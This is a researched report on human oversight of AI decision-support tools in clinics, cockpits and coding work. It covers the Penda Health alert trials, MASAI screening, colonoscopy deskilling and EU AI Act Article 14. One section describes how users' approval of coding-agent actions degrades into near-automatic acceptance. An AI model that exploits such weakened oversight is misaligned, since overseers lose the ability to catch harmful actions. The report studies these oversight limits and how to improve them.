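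People can't tell from a general warning which answers to check, and checking every one can take as long as doing the work unaided. Zhang and Reicherts interviewed airline pilots, who said they would not trust an AI system blindly but also rejected reviewing every recommendation. Zhang and his colleagues then tested a tool for choosing a diversion airport. It gathered information about nearby airports in a table and highlighted possible problems, but did not recommend an airport.

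Pilots were less likely to rely uncritically on this tool than on recommendations, and took about as long to decide. They decided faster only when they had both the table and a recommendation, apparently because they had already followed the information that led to the recommendation. This is the most promising result for anyone worried about time, and it fits Onnasch's finding that losses are greater when automation selects actions instead of only analysing information.

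### Short tasks, volunteers and planted errors

Most of these experiments last an hour or two. Zhang and Reicherts report that people relied increasingly on wrong recommendations over repeated sessions, even when the sessions were short and spread out over time. If so, a single session makes a tool look safer than it will be after months of use. Paid online volunteers also differ from professionals. In the 2026 meta-analysis, these volunteers gained less from AI than other participants, so experiments that use them may understate its benefits.

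The models tested also go out of date quickly. Models much stronger than GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ now exist, and a current one might ask a worried user better questions, so the study by Bean and colleagues is a weak guide to what chatbots can do today. Experiments with planted errors probably stay relevant longer, because a doctor's reaction to a plausible wrong diagnosis may not depend much on which model produced it. But they show only what happens when a model errs, and newer models may err less often or in ways that are harder to notice.

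Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that counting how often clinicians accept or reject advice misses much of what they do with it. A doctor may adopt part of a recommendation, or respond to a wrong diagnosis by ordering a test that turns out to be useful. A tool that works as a second opinion in an experiment may be useless in a clinic if its advice appears after the doctor has placed the order. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized trials have used written cases or structured tasks, where the doctor does not have to question a patient while reading the advice.

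### When a human reviewer adds errors

If an AI system is accurate enough, a person who reviews its answers may spoil more of them than they correct. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI system is right, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and *r* the share of its right answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. Review improves accuracy only if:

(1 − *a*)*c* > *ar*, or equivalently *a* < *c* / (*c* + *r*)

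*Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* gives enough detail to estimate these values. Examiners looked for signs of cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a gullet condition. In 16% of all cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis. The study's counts imply that the AI system was right in about 85% of cases, while examiners using it were right in about 74%. Examiners reached the correct diagnosis in 36% of the cases the system got wrong, and a wrong diagnosis in 19% of the cases it got right. At those rates, examiners' review would be more accurate than the AI system alone only if the system were right less than about 66% of the time.

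As models improve, it becomes harder for reviewers to raise accuracy. If the AI system were right 99% of the time and reviewers still corrected 36% of its mistakes, they could spoil no more than about one right answer in 275 without lowering overall accuracy, and the examiners spoiled about one in five.

One reply is that some errors are more harmful than others. A missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The examiners introduced about three errors for each one they avoided, so review would still be worthwhile if the avoided errors were on average more than three times as harmful as the introduced ones. Accuracy alone does not show whether they were, because that depends on which patients were involved.

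Another reply is that the AI systems in these comparisons relied on people to supply the facts of the case. The models that Bean and colleagues tested named a relevant condition 95% of the time because the researchers gave them the full scenario. In the physicians' trial, GPT-4 also received written cases. In a clinic, someone has to question and examine the patient, notice what matters and enter it. That work would still be necessary if doctors no longer had the final say, so "AI alone" is sometimes an arrangement that no hospital could adopt.

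A designer can also choose which cases people review. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases and a second check flags 20 cases, including 8 of the 10 mistakes. Reviewers with the examiners' habits would correct about three of those mistakes and spoil about two right answers. If they reviewed all 1,000 cases, they would correct between three and four mistakes and spoil about 186 right answers. Selective review helps here only because the second check is accurate. If it flagged 50 cases to find the same 8 mistakes, the reviewers would again spoil more answers than they corrected.

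In the 2024 meta-analysis, where the AI system was stronger, people using it did worse than the system alone but better than people without it, and they gained more than where the system was weaker. It therefore does not follow from the meta-analysis, as Wilson and colleagues infer, that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. Their objection to nominal oversight is more convincing. They point out that some European data-protection rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organization can avoid those obligations by adding a person who approves every decision, including the wrong ones.

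## AI decision-support tools in clinics, cockpits and software work

A clinician at work, unlike the participants in most of those experiments, has a patient in the room and others waiting, and may never read the AI system's advice. Trials in working clinics can measure whether clinicians read it, and some also track patient outcomes.

### Graded alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. In February 2024 Penda added a button to its medical records system that let clinicians get feedback on the visit from a language model. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct feedback.

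*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the redesigned tool, AI Consult. GPT-4o now checks the notes automatically whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the medication. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can still leave the decision unchanged. These levels resemble the ranking of warnings, cautions and advisories in a cockpit.

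Much of the design work concerned timing. Penda first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and was reluctant to change it. Early versions showed nothing when the notes were fine, so clinicians sat waiting in case an alert was coming. Penda also chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because their advice, even if better, might arrive after the clinician had made a decision.

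From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had it then rated the notes from 5,666 visits. The error rates below cover March and April and are worked out from the published reductions:

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction, first month | Relative reduction, March–April |
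|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the first weeks, the red alerts had little effect. Penda ran the same software invisibly for clinicians without the tool to count the alerts they would have received. In both groups, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then had respected colleagues explain the tool and coach clinicians one to one, and managers told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

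Korom and colleagues treat the larger reductions in March and April as evidence that active support matters. It probably does, but during the first month engineers also fixed a fault that had slowed the alerts, and cut the average response time to under three seconds. The study can't separate the effect of the support from the effect of the repair. Chance alone could also produce a gap as large as the one for diagnosis nearly one time in five.

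Some of the improvement in the ratings may also reflect fuller notes rather than better care, because the physicians judged what clinicians wrote and the tool prompts clinicians to write more. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several of its staff co-wrote the paper.

### The Kenyan trial with patient outcomes

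A randomized trial of an almost identical tool began at Penda days after the first study ended. The Gates Foundation funded it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers to see whether treatment failed within 14 days.

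The failure rate was 2.2% among patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% among the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw rate was higher with the tool while the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the two groups of clinicians saw very different shares of the patients at some clinics. In absolute terms, the plausible range is from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

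The notes improved again, and expert reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. But nearly all the patients recovered with or without the tool, so better decisions could do little to improve outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Air crashes are also rare, so studies that count them need very large samples too.

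An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed 20% of the alerts, partly followed 57% and disregarded 23%. The panel thought the clinician's choice unjustified in 72% of cases. Clinicians more often failed to act fully on correct advice than followed wrong advice, which is the usual concern in laboratory research. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, so it provides little evidence of what AI Consult could achieve with the coaching that Penda had used earlier.

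Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer who heard an abnormal sound in an infant's chest and credits the tool with the referral that led to a heart defect diagnosis. The trial would hardly register such a case, because a missed heart defect may not cause obvious trouble within 14 days.

### Drug alerts that prescribers overrode

Penda had good reason to worry about false alarms. Electronic prescribing systems have long warned doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, using fixed rules instead of a language model. In 2009 Thomas Isaac and colleagues reported that, among about 233,000 such alerts in US outpatient care, prescribers accepted 9% of drug interaction warnings and 23% of allergy warnings.

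Most of those alerts were not worth the interruption. In another 2009 study, Saul Weingart and colleagues used an expert panel to estimate that it took about 331 alerts to prevent one harmful drug reaction, and that a tenth of the alerts accounted for 60% of the reactions prevented. As with any alarm for a rare event, prescribers who had seen hundreds of useless warnings could reasonably expect the next one to be useless too.

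Hospitals have since cut interruptions by ranking alerts by severity. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same drug information, only one of which ranked its alerts. Prescribers accepted 29% of interaction alerts at the hospital that ranked them and 10% at the other. For the most severe interactions the figures were 100% and 34%, but the 100% was automatic because the system would not let prescribers continue until they had dropped one of the drugs. Language models may improve alerts further because they can read the whole note and leave out warnings that do not apply to the patient. Penda still had to loosen its thresholds after the first version raised too many red alerts about missing details of a patient's history.

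### AI in Swedish breast screening

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to this double reading or to a system that used AI to decide which mammograms needed two readers. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the image.

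This reduced the number of readings by 44%, says Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The final results, published in January 2026, concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, give these figures, to which ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) adds the counts:

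| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The trial was designed to test whether the AI system made screening more than 20% worse, as measured by interval cancers, and it ruled that out. It did not establish that AI cut interval cancers by 12%, as press reports said. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, and chance alone would often produce a difference of 11 cancers. Nearly halving the reading workload without a detectable loss is still a substantial result when radiologists are scarce.

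Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening than those without it, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the following two years. Many of the other 65 may be cancers that the next round of screening would have caught, and finding those sooner could still help. Others might never have caused symptoms. Later screening rounds should help to tell these apart.

MASAI did not compare different ways of showing the risk score or the marks, so we can't say how much the interface contributed. The biggest change was in the division of work, since the system selected which exams a second radiologist read. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that results for an AI tool in one role may not carry over to another, so MASAI's success is weak evidence about how well a pop-up that flags a possible problem with a doctor's treatment plan would work.

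### Colonoscopy after exposure to AI

AI systems can also mark possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy. Doctors judge the quality of these examinations by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported how this rate changed in examinations without AI after four Polish centres introduced the technology. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Scimex.

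The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. If loss of skill caused the drop, that is a large effect in a very short time.

*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the study compared two periods without randomly assigning anyone to use AI. Differences in patients or season may have affected the results, and the study had no comparison group of centres without AI.

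Other doctors accepted the finding but disputed its meaning. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that when a tool reliably looks for growths, endoscopists may turn their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the tool switched off, much as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators.

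In their reply, Budzyń and two of his colleagues called the study hypothesis-generating. They also said that trials of AI in general could overstate its benefit if clinicians who use it become worse at working without it. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 28% of patients before AI is introduced, and afterwards in 28% with AI and 22% without it. A trial that starts at that point would report a gain of six percentage points, although patients are no better off than before AI.

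A Norwegian study has since failed to find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
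|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian study, neither experienced nor inexperienced endoscopists did significantly worse after AI than before. For the experienced group, the 95% confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp extends down to a 24% reduction, short of the adjusted 31% reduction in the Polish study. The results therefore seem to conflict, but the studies measured different things. The Norwegian study did not count growths smaller than 5 mm, which might be the main ones a less watchful endoscopist misses. It also compared one period with another, and three of the inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

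The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* takes a reassuring view of another study, by Okumura and colleagues. Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, so the disagreement is not between rival research groups. Loss of skill from AI is plausible, and the pilots in Casner's study had trouble with the thinking tasks that automation usually did for them, but one before-and-after comparison is not enough to establish that AI causes loss of skill in medicine.

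### Language models in simulated cockpits

Cockpit tools that use language models are at a much earlier stage. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connects GPT-4o to a simulated Airbus A320neo. The tool responds only when the aircraft issues a warning or caution, or the pilot asks a question. It then collects flight data, alert messages, and information on the weather and nearby runways, retrieves the ten most relevant passages from the manuals, and writes a recommendation.

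Three professional pilots tried an AI decision-support tool in two scenarios. In one, they had a probable fuel leak and had to choose an airport. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed on the final approach to Seattle in poor weather, and the tool advised them to continue the landing. The pilots liked how it compared possible diversions, but wanted to speak to it instead of typing. Those who followed its advice finished sooner than those who didn't. With three pilots, no comparison group and no planted errors, the study cannot show whether the tool makes flying safer.

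A pilot dealing with a fuel leak in cruise has time to check the runway length and weather behind a recommendation, but a pilot on final approach has only seconds and can do little more than accept or reject it. Schlichting and colleagues expect such tools to be most useful to private pilots, who have less training than airline crews. However, these pilots are probably also the least able to recognize a plausible mistake, as the inexperienced radiologists were.

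*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cockpit interface designed to adapt to the pilot's mental workload. A light sensor on the head estimates workload from blood flow in the front of the brain. When the pilot seems overloaded, a language model reduces the guidance to essential visual cues, and when the pilot seems underoccupied, it adds speech, text and detail. Eight licensed pilots worked through a pre-flight checklist in virtual reality. With the adaptive guidance, they finished faster and spent more time at a suitable workload than with unadapted or randomly varied guidance. However, pilots may misunderstand an interface that changes by itself, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that users may find unexpected changes disruptive.

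Neither prototype would be ready for an airliner. US certification rules, like similar European ones, require cockpit equipment to behave in a way that is predictable and unambiguous to the crew, and to help the crew manage their errors. A language model that can word its answer differently each time does not fit easily with these rules.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than the FAA in writing requirements specifically for AI. Its 2024 concept paper distinguishes AI that assists people, AI that works in a team with them, and more autonomous systems, and sets human factors objectives for the first two. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first detailed regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI. The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out principles rather than detailed requirements. They include treating AI as a tool rather than a person, and distinguishing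 systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use, since engineers can test the first kind in a fixed state.

### Approving what a software agent does

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself to complete a programming task. By default, many agents ask the user for approval before taking actions that could do harm. This is level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation.

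Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in 2026 that users approve 93% of these requests. Most of the actions may well be harmless, so the figure does not prove that users approve carelessly. But if one action in 1,000 would do serious damage, a developer who sees 100 requests a day will meet a dangerous one about once every two working weeks, and few people would read the thousandth request as carefully as the first.

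In another 2026 report, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. As they gain experience, users seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That could be a sensible use of attention, but an agent that runs without individual approvals also gives people more to interrupt. The figures come from the company that sells the product, and they don't show how many harmful actions users missed. Measuring that would take an experiment with planted errors.

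Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people get worse at overseeing AI agents as they use them. Users have to pursue a goal, judge each step and foresee its consequences while the agent produces text faster than they can read it, so they take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In the paper's account, users also practise the underlying skill less over time, which makes them worse at noticing when the agent is wrong. If developers of AI systems then train on users' approvals, careless approvals could reinforce the agent's mistakes in the next model.

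The first half of this argument is strong because it matches what Bainbridge, Parasuraman and others found about monitoring, and a coding agent gives its user more to monitor than an autopilot does. The claim that oversight wears down the overseer has weaker evidence, much of it from self-reports and from tasks other than overseeing agents. The results from the Norwegian endoscopists show that a period of AI use does not always reduce skill. Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as a possibility but did not measure it.

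They ask developers to add deliberate pauses at important decisions and displays that help users catch up on what an agent is doing. Employers should rotate reviewers, teach them to recognize fatigue and keep their skills in use. A simpler remedy is automatic protection that lets the agent ask for approval less often. Anthropic reported in 2025 that confining the agent to a restricted area of the computer, where it could do little damage, cut its requests for approval by 84%. The same reduction would cut the requests in the developer's case above from 100 a day to 16.

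### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when people use the system's recommendations to make decisions.

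Laws rarely name a finding from human factors research, but awareness is a modest remedy, as the experiments on training and warnings showed. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do, with little about whether anyone can do it at each decision. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that people have to catch. A provider could measure that share by planting errors, as experimenters do, and the result would be better evidence of effective oversight than a line in the manual.

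For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article also requires, with some exceptions, that two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Confirming the match separately helps keep their mistakes independent.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them in a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as many medical devices.

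Article 14 would therefore cover few of the tools described here. AI for reading mammograms in Sweden is the clearest candidate. Penda's clinics are outside the EU, and ordinary coding assistance is not on the high-risk list. Aircraft have their own safety law. The EU has to bring that law into line with the Act's requirements, which is partly why EASA made its proposal.

### How the conditions differ from aviation's

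Boeing and Airbus have to show regulators that a cockpit system meets detailed requirements before an airline can use it, and must seek approval for later changes. Penda adjusted its alert thresholds and its instructions to the model during the first month of use, in response to clinicians' complaints. These changes improved the tool quickly, but they also meant that the tool at the end of the month was not quite the one Penda had tested at the start.

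Frequent model updates make rare errors hard to measure. Being 95% confident that a tool makes a dangerous error less than once in 100,000 uses requires about 300,000 uses without one. Penda records 400,000 visits a year, so this would take about nine months. If the model changes every month, the count must restart each time unless someone can show that the change did not affect the rate of dangerous errors. Agweyu and colleagues, who tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, describe their result as a benchmark for its time.

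Airline pilots train in simulators regularly throughout their careers, practising failures they may never meet in flight, and an airline would retrain a pilot who kept ignoring terrain warnings. Penda's clinicians had initial training and then several weeks of coaching. Most improved, but those who left the most red alerts unresolved got worse towards the end.

Any Penda employee can report a safety concern through an internal system, and the company's staff found no case in which the tool's advice had directly caused harm. But clinics elsewhere that use the same model have no equivalent of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, so they may never hear of a problem that Penda has found, much as TWA's crew never heard of United's near miss.

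Clinics are ahead of aviation in testing their tools through randomized comparisons. Regulators required terrain warnings across whole fleets, so nobody could compare similar crews with and without them. Penda could switch on its alerts for a random half of its clinicians and record what the others would have seen, and MASAI randomly assigned more than 100,000 women. A software company could test two versions of an approval request in the same way, and would collect enough decisions to compare them far sooner than an airline would.
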